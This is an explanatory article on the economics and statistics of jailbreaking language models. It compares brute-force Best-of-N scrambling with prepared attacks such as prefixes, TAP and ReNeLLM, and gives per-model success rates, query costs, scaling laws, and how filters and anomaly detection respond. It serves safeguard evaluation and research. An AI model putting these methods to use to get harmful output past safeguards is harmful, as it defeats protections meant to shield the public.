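# Brute-force and precision jailbreaking: what each costs, and how anomaly detection changes the return

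## Two ways to spend effort on a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks usually target large language models, which generate text in reply to written input. Companies offer these models to the public with restrictions on, for example, help with fraud or cyberattacks. Because some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour while others unblock a wide range of harmful output, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a framework for describing their severity. A universal jailbreak, which works across many different harmful requests, is especially valuable to an attacker, who can find it once and reuse it.

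People look for jailbreaks in two broad ways. The brute-force approach is to send many variations of a request, each with a small chance of success. The precision approach is to spend expertise or computation on a few inputs that are each more likely to work. Which approach is more worthwhile depends on how much queries, computing time and expertise cost the attacker. It also depends on whether the defender watches for strange text or long runs of related queries, which makes each extra query riskier.

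### The layers a jailbreak must pass

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. System safeguards prevent harmful behaviour when a person already has access, while others deny access to people who would misuse the model. A third category covers maintaining both as new jailbreaks appear.

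A large developer runs several defenses at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released its model Astra, lists refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. After a model's initial training, the developer trains it further to refuse certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate model that determines whether a query or answer should be blocked. OpenAI also uses classifiers that work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. Offline detection examines an account's traffic outside the live exchange, so an attacker may get a harmful answer before the company restricts or closes the account.

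The chance that a single query gets past every layer is the product of its chances of passing each one. If a model complies with one in ten variations of a request, and a classifier misses one in a hundred of those, then one variation in a thousand gets through both. These numbers are invented, but they show how two imperfect layers can together block most attempts and still let through an attacker who tries enough variations.

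### What an attacker can spend

Brute force and precision are the ends of a range, and an attack can sit near one end by one measure and near the other end by another. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts target calls and attacker calls separately. A target call is one query to the model under attack, and an attacker call is one query to a helper model that writes or rewrites the attack. If a program has its helper redraft a prompt fifty times and sends only the final draft, the company that runs the target sees one query, although the attacker has made fifty-one calls in total.

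Calls to the target system are the one resource that every attacker with black-box access, who sees only the system's outputs as an ordinary customer does, must use. Companies restrict these calls with quotas and rate limits, and He and colleagues point out that repeated adversarial queries can also trigger abuse detection, warnings and suspension. An iterative attack is an automated search that uses the response to each query to choose the next, so it may need many calls.

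An attacker with white-box access, meaning possession of the model's weights, can run a private copy unmonitored, as often as the hardware allows. The attacker can also use offline computation to prepare an attack on an open model for later use against a closed one. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and report the large totals in trillions (TFLOPs). In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue for counting the whole attack in FLOPs, including the target's work, the helper's and any optimisation. A FLOP count does not depend on the machine, and it can be converted into energy, GPU-hours or dollars with a factor for the hardware or the contract.

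He and colleagues object that the resources do not substitute for each other. Two attacks with equal FLOPs may differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the target's operator, and outsiders generally cannot learn how many FLOPs a closed model uses per answer. FLOPs are a sensible unit for judging whether anyone has the resources to carry out an attack, but a poor one for judging whether the defender would notice it, because computation on the attacker's own machine leaves no trace in the defender's logs.

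*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the expected monetary cost of finding a universal jailbreak as roughly the price per attempt, times the number of candidate attacks the attacker tries before one works, times the number of attempts per candidate. A jailbreak that works once may have been lucky, so an attacker who wants a reliable one has to test it on many requests. At a hypothetical price of one cent per attempt, testing 200 candidates 30 times each would cost $60. An attacker can pay less by screening candidates with a few attempts each and running the full test only on the promising ones.

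Expert time is harder to price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a companion post from the research organisation FAR.AI, bases its headline dollar figures on a low-effort attacker and warns that an expert could learn from partial successes and do better. Hours of skilled work can replace thousands of queries, but few people have the skill, and an expert may work for a week without producing a jailbreak.

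The last resource is the attacker's standing with the company. A safety classifier or monitor can flag a query as potentially harmful. Flags may have no consequences at first, but enough of them can get the attacker banned, who would then have to pay for a new account.

### The odds of repeated tries

A short calculation shows how far repetition can go. Let p be the chance that one query succeeds, and suppose that the queries succeed or fail independently of each other. One query fails with probability 1 − p. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out in their derivation, independence allows one to multiply these failure chances, so all N queries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

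P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Take p = 0.001 for a brute-force attack and p = 0.3 for a precision attack.

| Queries sent (N) | p = 0.001 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | over 99.9% |

A thousand queries, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, make at least one success somewhat more likely than not. For a 95% chance of success, the brute-force attacker needs 2,995 queries and the precision attacker needs nine.

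The average number of queries up to the first success is 1/p, which is 1,000 for the brute-force attack and about 3.3 for the precision attack. If a query costs one cent, brute force costs about $10 per success, and precision costs about three cents plus the cost of preparation. For a single request, preparation is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than about $10, which would pay for only a small part of an expert's day. If the same preparation works for a hundred requests, the attacker can spend nearly $1,000 on it and still pay less than brute force would cost. This is why universal jailbreaks and the precision approach tend to occur together.

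The formula assumes that p is the same for every query, but in practice it changes. Resending the same prompt to a deterministic model gains nothing, so a brute-force attacker needs randomness in either the model's replies or the prompt variations. An iterative attacker tries to raise p by learning from earlier queries. The defender can also lower p, as OpenAI does by making Astra refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts it has assessed as higher risk. Requests also differ in difficulty, so one value of p rarely fits a whole test set.

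### Work factor, and why a success rate needs a budget

In computer security, the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, took the idea from analysts of physical security and illustrated it with a four-letter password. There are 26^4, or 456,976, such passwords. A person typing one guess every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, which is enough protection for some purposes. A computer that tries a million per second would need less than half a second. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker's equipment. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, includes this in the definition, as the effort or time an intruder can expect to spend "when using specified amounts of expertise and resources". Similarly, the AI Security Institute advises AI developers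 to state which threat actors their safeguards are for.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the idea applied widely. Many protections have no list of keys to try, so an intruder has to find a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Jailbreaks have the same difficulty. No one can list all the inputs that might work on a language model, so any value of p has to come from trials, and it holds only for the kinds of attack tried. The effort required is easier to forecast for a brute-force attack with a steady p than for a precision attack, where a single good idea can make an earlier estimate worthless.

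Researchers mostly report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. Too often, people quote the rate without the budget. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, an attacker asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. With a budget of ten queries, the ASR is 100% for both, although breaking the second model took ten times the effort.

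The name "attack success rate" is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but the figure is usually the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, so repetition alone can raise it. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. They chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one method 392 sampled responses per request and its rival only one. They liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

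Repetition also magnifies scoring mistakes. A human or automated judge decides whether each response counts as a success, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how the judge's errors distort an ASR even with one try per request. Over many tries, the errors accumulate by the same formula as the successes. If a judge wrongly passes one response in a hundred, and its errors are independent, a useless attack would appear to succeed on about 40% of requests after 50 tries at each. A high success rate from a brute-force attack is therefore a reason to check the judge before drawing conclusions about the model.

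Several measures adjust ASR for the effort an attack takes. ASR@B, from He and colleagues, is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within B target calls. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) keeps a single score but gives each success less weight the more steps it took. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget per request by the ASR, which gives the average budget per success. An attack that uses 20 target calls on average and succeeds on half the requests uses 40 calls per success. Dividing the budget per success with a defence in place by the budget without it gives the factor by which the defence has raised the effort required. TRACE's measure is the closest of these to a work factor, although it depends on the unit the tester chose.

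Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude from the comparison with older security work that defenders should try to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, and need not wait for perfect robustness. Shirey's glossary makes a similar point about vulnerabilities in general, which may be tolerable when they are very hard to exploit or when the attacker stands to gain little. The argument is strong for petty fraud, where a few extra dollars per attempt can wipe out the profit, but weaker when a single success is worth almost any price to the attacker.

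### Anomaly detection and its mistakes

Anomaly detection means finding inputs or patterns of use that differ from ordinary traffic, such as garbled text that no normal customer would write, or an account that sends hundreds of versions of one question. The defender can do this without recognising the harmful request itself.

A stateless defence judges each query alone. A stateful defence also uses earlier queries from the same conversation, the same account or sometimes many accounts. OpenAI's work on letting its safeguards use context across conversations is an example of a stateful defence. Seeing earlier queries helps most against brute force, because one odd rewording of a request may pass for a typing error but is much easier to judge when the defender can also see the 999 rewordings before it.

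Even without memory of this sort, sending more queries raises the attacker's risk of being flagged, by the same formula that raises the chance of a successful jailbreak. If each query independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, three queries have about a 3% chance of producing at least one flag. A thousand queries will almost certainly produce at least one, and will produce ten on average.

Acting on every flag is a problem because it also blocks harmless queries and conversations, which are called false positives. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless queries or conversations that a defence blocks. Even a low FPR produces many false positives, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a service receives a million harmless queries and 100 harmful ones a day, a detector that catches every harmful query and has an FPR of 0.1% would block 1,100 queries, of which only 100,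 or about 9%, would be harmful. OpenAI warned Astra's users to expect some false positives, including interruptions to long-running AI agent tasks and to work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

Heavy users get the most false positives. At the same 0.1% rate, and with independent errors, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless queries has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, so a company that closed accounts at the first flag would soon close its best customers' accounts.

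## Best-of-N: many random variations of one request

Best-of-N is the standard example of the brute-force approach. A program makes small random changes to the surface of a harmful request and sends the result to the target, and a grader model checks whether the reply is harmful. If it isn't, the program goes back to the original request, makes new random changes and tries again, until one succeeds or it has made N tries. For text, the changes are mostly shuffled letters and random capitals, and a person can still read the request. The program doesn't use failed tries to choose later changes, so an attacker can send all N at once, and needs only black-box access.

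### The 2024 experiment

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested the method on the leading models of the time. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They set each model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to 1, and used GPT-4o to grade the replies.

Over thousands of tries, even an accurate grader makes mistakes. The program therefore ignored replies that were very short or only restated the request, and people checked every reply that GPT-4o had marked as a success. They accepted a reply if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. This check made some of the results slightly too low, because the program stopped working on a request as soon as GPT-4o marked a reply as a success. If a person then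 overruled GPT-4o, the request counted as a failure, even though more tries might have succeeded.

The ASRs below are averages over 100 runs that the researchers simulated by resampling the recorded tries. The costs are in US dollars and cover the target's replies and the grader.

| Model | ASR, N = 100 | ASR, N = 1,000 | ASR, N = 10,000 | Cost, N = 100 | Cost, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
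| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | $3.21 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | $13.11 | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | $8.66 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | $13.52 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | $21.67 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | $34.28 | $3,428 |

When the researchers sent each request once, without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. On that test alone, both models would have looked almost perfectly safe.

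The attack also worked on models with extra protection. Circuit breaking is a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output. It lowered the ASR on a small Llama 3 model, but only to 52%. The plain attack reached just 5% on Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, but 67% after the researchers tailored the system prompt. With up to 7,200 tries, a version that varied images of written text reached 56% on GPT-4o, and one that varied recordings of spoken requests reached about 71% on GPT-4o's voice interface.

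The useful variation came mostly from the random changes to the prompts rather than from randomness in the model's replies. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending the unchanged requests 500 times at temperature 1. On the three text models they compared, the random changes produced between 3.5 and 22 times the ASR of plain resending. They also ran the full attack at temperature 0, where a model's replies hardly vary. The ASR fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

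The successful prompts produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time when the researchers sent them again at temperature 1, with rates ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also could not find any pattern linking the changes that worked to the content of the request. An attacker who succeeds this way has mostly been lucky and has to start again for the next request.

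### What the tries cost

The first tries give the most successes per dollar. On GPT-4o, 100 tries reach an ASR of 49.4% for $8.66. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tries costs another $779 and adds only 14 percentage points. Between 53% and 71% of the successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 tries, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

Hughes and colleagues do not state whether these total costs cover one request or all 159. A success on GPT-4o at N = 100 costs about 11 cents if $8.66 covers the whole set, and about $17.50 if it covers one request. The totals also rise almost exactly in proportion to N, so they apparently include tries that an attacker would skip by stopping at the first success. For the cheapest targets, about 95% of the money went to the grader, and an attacker could use a cheaper one.

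None of the totals includes lost accounts, so an attack with a low dollar total can still be hard to sustain for an attacker who has to keep an account open.

### Adding a fixed prefix

Hughes and colleagues also combined brute force with preparation. They searched for a prefix, a fixed piece of text that goes before every request, then ran Best-of-N on the prefix and request together. For the GPT and Gemini models, a helper model wrote a prefix, tested it on four requests at once and revised it for up to 30 rounds. Each search takes at most 120 calls to the target model, but the researchers ran many searches. The method did not work on the Claude models, so there they used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

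| Model | ASR at N = 6,000, plain | ASR at N = 6,000, with prefix | Tries with prefix to match the plain attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prefix alone had an ASR of 6.3%. With the prefix and random changes together, the attack needed 218 tries to reach the ASR that the plain attack reached in 6,000, a 28-fold reduction in queries. The cost falls by less, because a prefix with 100 worked examples makes every query much longer, and companies charge by length. But the number of queries may matter more than the cost to an attacker who is mainly worried about detection.

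### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models behind the 2024 scores, but the method still worked on some later ones. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, one of the researchers reported an ASR of 69.2% after 3,000 tries on o1-mini, an early model that reasons before it answers. GPT-4o-mini was near 90% at the same point. The version that Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) presented at NeurIPS also lists o1 among the systems the attack gets past. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini and reached 93% or 89% after 1,000 tries, depending on the judge. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested three small open models and reached 89% on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B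 after only 100 tries.

These are small or older models, and the evidence about the strongest recent ones is indirect because it comes from other kinds of jailbreak. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on resistance to three groups of jailbreaks. GPT-4o scored 51 and Claude 3.5 scored 71, while GPT-5 scored 90 and Claude 4.5 scored 98. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest of four attack families succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Claude Fable 5. Newer models resist many attacks much better than those of 2024, but a success rate per attempt does not show how often 10,000 attempts at a request would succeed. That depends on whether the successes are spread across many requests or concentrated on a few.

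### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their results fit a simple formula:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of requests the attack has failed to break. This relationship is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and b sets the slope. Each tenfold increase in N divides −log(ASR) by 10^b.

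The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how slow this is. Its −log(ASR) was 0.887 at 100 tries, 0.467 at 1,000 and 0.249 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in tries almost halved it, which gives a b of about 0.28. If the trend continued, an ASR of 95% would take about three million tries per request, and the total cost would rise from $1,352 to about $410,000. Nobody has run the attack that far. Within the tested range, Hughes and colleagues forecast the text ASR at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although the forecasts tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

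The power law is surprising because the chance that all N tries at a single request fail, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this for each request in the data from the 2024 experiment, but found that the average over all requests fell much more slowly. They traced the difference to the unequal difficulty of the requests.

For example, if half the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.0001, the average p is about 0.05.

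| Tries (N) | ASR, easy half | ASR, hard half | Average ASR | ASR if every request had the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 0.1% | 32.6% | 40.2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 50.5% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 54.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 81.6% | over 99.9% |

After 100 tries, the attack has broken practically all the easy requests, so almost all later tries go to the hard ones. The average p doesn't predict how those tries will do, because it comes almost entirely from the easy half. The average is also misleading in real data. On Gemma-2-9B, 4.28% of the individual tries by Zhang and colleagues succeeded. If every request had been equally difficult, 100 tries would have broken about 99% of them, but they broke 62%.

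With only two levels of difficulty, the average ASR rises, stalls near 50% and rises again. A smooth power law requires a wide spread of difficulties, with enough requests at the very hard end. After N tries, the attack has probably broken the requests whose p is well above 1/N, but probably not those whose p is well below it. The share of failures is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N, and it follows a power law if that share shrinks as a power of 1/N.

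Schaeffer and colleagues made the argument exact. Suppose that, for small p, the density of requests with success chance p is close to C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. For small p, the failure chance (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN). Averaging it over the requests gives

share of failures ≈ ∫ e^(−pN) × C × p^(b−1) dp ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard function that extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent b in the power law is thus a fact about the hardest requests. A low b means that many requests have success chances close to zero, and repetition gains little. They also proved the converse, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the success chances must be distributed in this way near zero.

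Other evidence from the experiment fits this explanation. The number of tries needed for a first success varied by several orders of magnitude across requests. Requests that were hard for one model also tended to be hard for others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The exception to the power law, Llama 3 8B, fits too. On that model, failures fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack could break every request in the set within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average decline.

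The power law is of little direct use to an attacker who needs one particular answer. That attacker's request has a single unknown probability p of succeeding on each try, so it takes 1/p tries on average, which may be ten or a million. The power law is more useful to someone who would be satisfied with answers to many different requests, or to a developer who wants to know how many requests in a test set the model would still refuse under a larger attack.

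### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Running thousands of tries on every request is expensive for a developer as well. Feng and colleagues designed SABER to predict the ASR at a large N from a small sample. The developer first makes n tries at each request, for example 100, and counts the successes. Treating each request's observed success rate as its true p and applying (1 − p)^N would underestimate the risk. A request with no successes in 100 tries would get p = 0 and be predicted never to break, although its real p could easily be 0.002.

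SABER instead assumes that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A request with no successes then counts as evidence that p is small, without fixing it at zero. For large N, the Beta assumption leads to

ASR at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

This is again a power law, with α in the place of b. A larger α means that failures fall faster as N grows. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth in risk, which contradicts their formula.)

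The version that usually worked best starts from the ASR observed at n tries and uses only α to extend it:

predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has an ASR of 80% after 100 tries and α is 0.4. Going to 1,000 tries multiplies the 20% failure rate by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.4. That lowers the failure rate to 8%, so the predicted ASR is 92%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on the 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. SABER used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 tries, with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR was 92.6% according to one judge, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple method 77.2%. SABER's largest error in the twelve cases was about 6 points, for the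 same attack and model with the other judge.

The method can also estimate how many tries an attack needs to reach a target ASR. For random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted that 466 tries would reach 95%, and the true number was 484. A defender could use such an estimate to limit each account's tries before the risk becomes unacceptable. The estimate holds only for the combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests used to fit α and β. The choice of attack matters especially. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes started with a lower ASR than an attack that used a specially trained model, but had a higher ASR by the fifteenth try.

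### When failures fall exponentially

Under the power law, the requests that still fail after repeated attempts are increasingly hard to jailbreak. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the attacker first adds text that an automated search has optimised to make the model more likely to comply. They sampled replies from Llama and OLMo models with and without such text, which was produced by two published search methods, GCG and AutoDAN. The share of failures fell as a power of the number of samples without the added text, but could fall exponentially with it.

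Their formula covers both cases. Let k be the number of samples per request. For large k,

share of failures ≈ c × Γ(ν + 1) × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The factor k^(−ν) is the familiar power law, with ν in place of b. The factor e^(−μk) is exponential, and μ depends on the safest requests. To derive the formula, Halder and colleagues assume that the chance that a single reply to a request is safe has an upper limit of e^(−μ) across all requests. They also assume that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of this limit is about c × ε^ν.

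If the limit is 1, μ is zero and the exponential factor disappears. Some requests are then so close to perfectly safe that a few remain unbroken after any number of samples. If the limit is below 1, even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful reply, so enough samples will break it. If that minimum is 1%, μ is about 0.01, and the exponential factor falls to 0.37 after 100 samples and 0.00004 after 1,000. The researchers call this change a crossover because the curve looks like a power law at first and then drops steeply.

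This matters for the choice between brute force and precision because it suggests that preparation can change the return on every later query. An unprepared attacker needs more and more queries for each further success, but good enough preparation may leave no hard requests to slow the attack.

The effect depends on the model. Halder and colleagues found that an optimised input produced the faster decline on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, while a much stronger one, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, kept the slower power law under attack. One comparison between a strong and a weak model cannot establish a general rule, but the prefix results from 2024 point in a similar direction. Roughly estimated from two points on each curve, the exponent b is 0.28 without the prefix and 0.29 with it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.38 and 0.42 for GPT-4o. The prefix therefore greatly reduced the number of tries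 on these two models but hardly changed the slope. It made the slope steeper on Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.29 to 0.48, and flatter on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) suggests another possible explanation for the exponential decline, the finite size of the test set. Once the attack has probably broken every request except the hardest, the remaining failures come from that one, and the chance that every attempt on a single request fails always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. In Biroli's data, smaller sets reached this point after fewer attempts. An optimised input could bring this point within reach of an ordinary experiment by making every request easier to break. If this explanation is right, a steep drop on a benchmark of a few hundred requests is weak evidence of what would happen on a larger set with harder requests.

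Biroli also disputes the power law itself. He borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap and escapes when a random jolt carries it over a barrier. In the jailbreak version, each request has a fixed barrier α, and each random variation of it adds a further barrier η of random height. The chance of a harmful reply is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

where T is the model's temperature. (This α is unrelated to the one in SABER.) When Biroli fitted the model to five open models, the resulting success chances had fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The exponent should therefore rise slowly as N grows. On the open model he examined most closely, it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

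The trap model also predicted results more accurately than SABER's Beta distribution on the two open models where Biroli compared them. He used data from up to 100 variations per request to predict the share of failures at up to 10,000 variations. The trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta distribution's by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. This is good evidence against relying on a fixed exponent far beyond the data. The evidence is weaker for commercial systems, because Biroli tested models with only 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added noise to their internal representation of the text, which requires white-box access. He found the same structure when he changed characters instead.

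He checked the automated judges with a blind human audit of 500 replies. Only 14% of the replies that one judge had marked as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The curve had a similar shape with either judge, but the number of tries needed to reach a given ASR differed, which is a reason for caution with all such curves.

### What a filter does to the curve

Most of these experiments attack a model with no separate filter in front of it. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, added a second language model that read each prompt and decided whether it was dangerous or looked like an attempt to trick the target. Because a single verdict can vary, the second model judged each prompt several times, and a "yes" counted twice as much as a "no". This filter blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had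 published and at least 99.8% of 1,000 successful prompts from a new run against Llama 3 8B.

The filter blocked none of 250 ordinary prompts when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one when it used the small Llama 3 8B. This is promising, but 250 prompts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 1%, which would be far too high for a busy service. The filter also makes 5 extra model calls per prompt with Claude and 25 with Llama, for harmless traffic as well as attacks.

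A jailbreak can still get past a filter that misses one harmful prompt in 500. In the new run, 26,946 of 795,000 random variations had succeeded against the unprotected model. With the filter, about 54 of them would still get through, or one for every 15,000 variations sent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore expect the filter to make the attack about 500 times harder without changing the exponent of the power law. If the filter divides every p by 500, then 10,000 tries achieve only what 20 did before. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even 50 tries reached an ASR of only 33.5%.

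In the LessWrong discussion, by contrast, one of the Best-of-N researchers expected classifiers to change the slope significantly and said circuit breaking had already changed it a little. Schaeffer and colleagues' result shows that the answer depends on whether the filter is equally good on all requests. If it is, the slope stays the same, but a filter that catches variations of some requests much more reliably than others can create a new group of very hard requests and flatten the curve. Neither side had measured a full curve with a filter in place. Armstrong and colleagues also took their prompts from attacks on unprotected models, so their results do not cover an attacker who prepares for the filter.

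Zhang and colleagues tested the plain attack against SAGE, a defence that Ding and colleagues published in 2025. SAGE tells the target to assess the request before it answers. With 100 tries per request, SAGE reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 92% to zero on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62% to zero on Gemma-2-9B.

The random changes may even help a filter. Armstrong and colleagues' Llama filter missed two of the 159 HarmBench requests in their original wording, but it blocked at least 99.8% of the scrambled prompts in every set they tried. They suggest that the scrambling made the prompts look more suspicious. That can help even a filter that sees only one prompt at a time, and a stateful defence stops Best-of-N more easily still.

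## Eleven attacks compared on an equal number of queries

Best-of-N got its highest scores from thousands of tries per request, while many rival attacks stop after twenty or thirty, so their published success rates don't show which attack makes better use of each query. He et al. gave eleven black-box attacks the same limit on target calls, in a protocol they named Fair-ASR, and counted attacker calls separately. They chose target calls as the measure because every black-box attack must make them and a tester can count them even on a closed model. Every reply from the target counts, including refusals, blocked replies and any that an attack uses only to warm up.

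### The attacks and the measures

The eleven attacks fall into three families. Three attacks use hand-crafted templates, which are fixed texts written in advance that can be used with any request. One attack, Best-of-N, uses random variation. The other seven use a helper model to rewrite the request, and most of these use the target's replies to guide the next rewrite.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is one such guided search. A helper model writes several variations of the request, and an evaluator model discards the least promising ones before they reach the target. TAP sends the rest to the target, the evaluator scores the replies, and the best-scoring variations become the starting points for the next round. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reported a 90% ASR on GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries. PAIR, an earlier method that revises each prompt without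 branching, reached 60% with 37.7. Without the discarding step, TAP needed nearly twice as many queries. ReNeLLM, from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), also relies on guided rewriting but does most of its work before it contacts the target.

He and colleagues ran the attacks against two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o, with up to 100 target calls per request. The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench, and a second used 100 from JailbreakBench, another public collection. The helper was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4. The targets ran at temperature 0, so any variety in Best-of-N had to come from the prompts.

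The protocol uses average target calls (ATC) as well as ASR@B, the share of requests broken within B target calls. For ATC, a request that the attack breaks on its seventh call counts as 7, and a request it never breaks counts as the full budget. If an attack with a budget of 100 breaks three requests on calls 2, 10 and 40 and fails on a fourth, its ASR@100 is 75% and its ATC is (2 + 10 + 40 + 100) / 4 = 38.

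The table gives the HarmBench results, with averages over all five targets. The template attacks have no ATC because they run out of templates after five or eight calls.

| Attack | Average ASR | Average target calls | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, gpt-oss-120b | ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 90.7% | – | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
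| CipherChat (5 templates) | 88.5% | – | 84.5% | 76.5% | 96.0% |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 48.8 | 96.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 72.5% |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 | 78.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 80.4 | 29.5% | 11.0% | 29.5% |
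| DeepInception (8 templates) | 24.1% | – | 56.5% | 0.0% | 34.0% |

Best-of-N uses no helper, but it beat six of the seven attacks that do. Its 54.5% success rate on GPT-4o is close to the 49.4% that Hughes and colleagues found at 100 tries in 2024, although the requests and judge differed. Dividing ATC by ASR gives about 52 target calls per success for Best-of-N, 57 for TAP and 4 for ReNeLLM.

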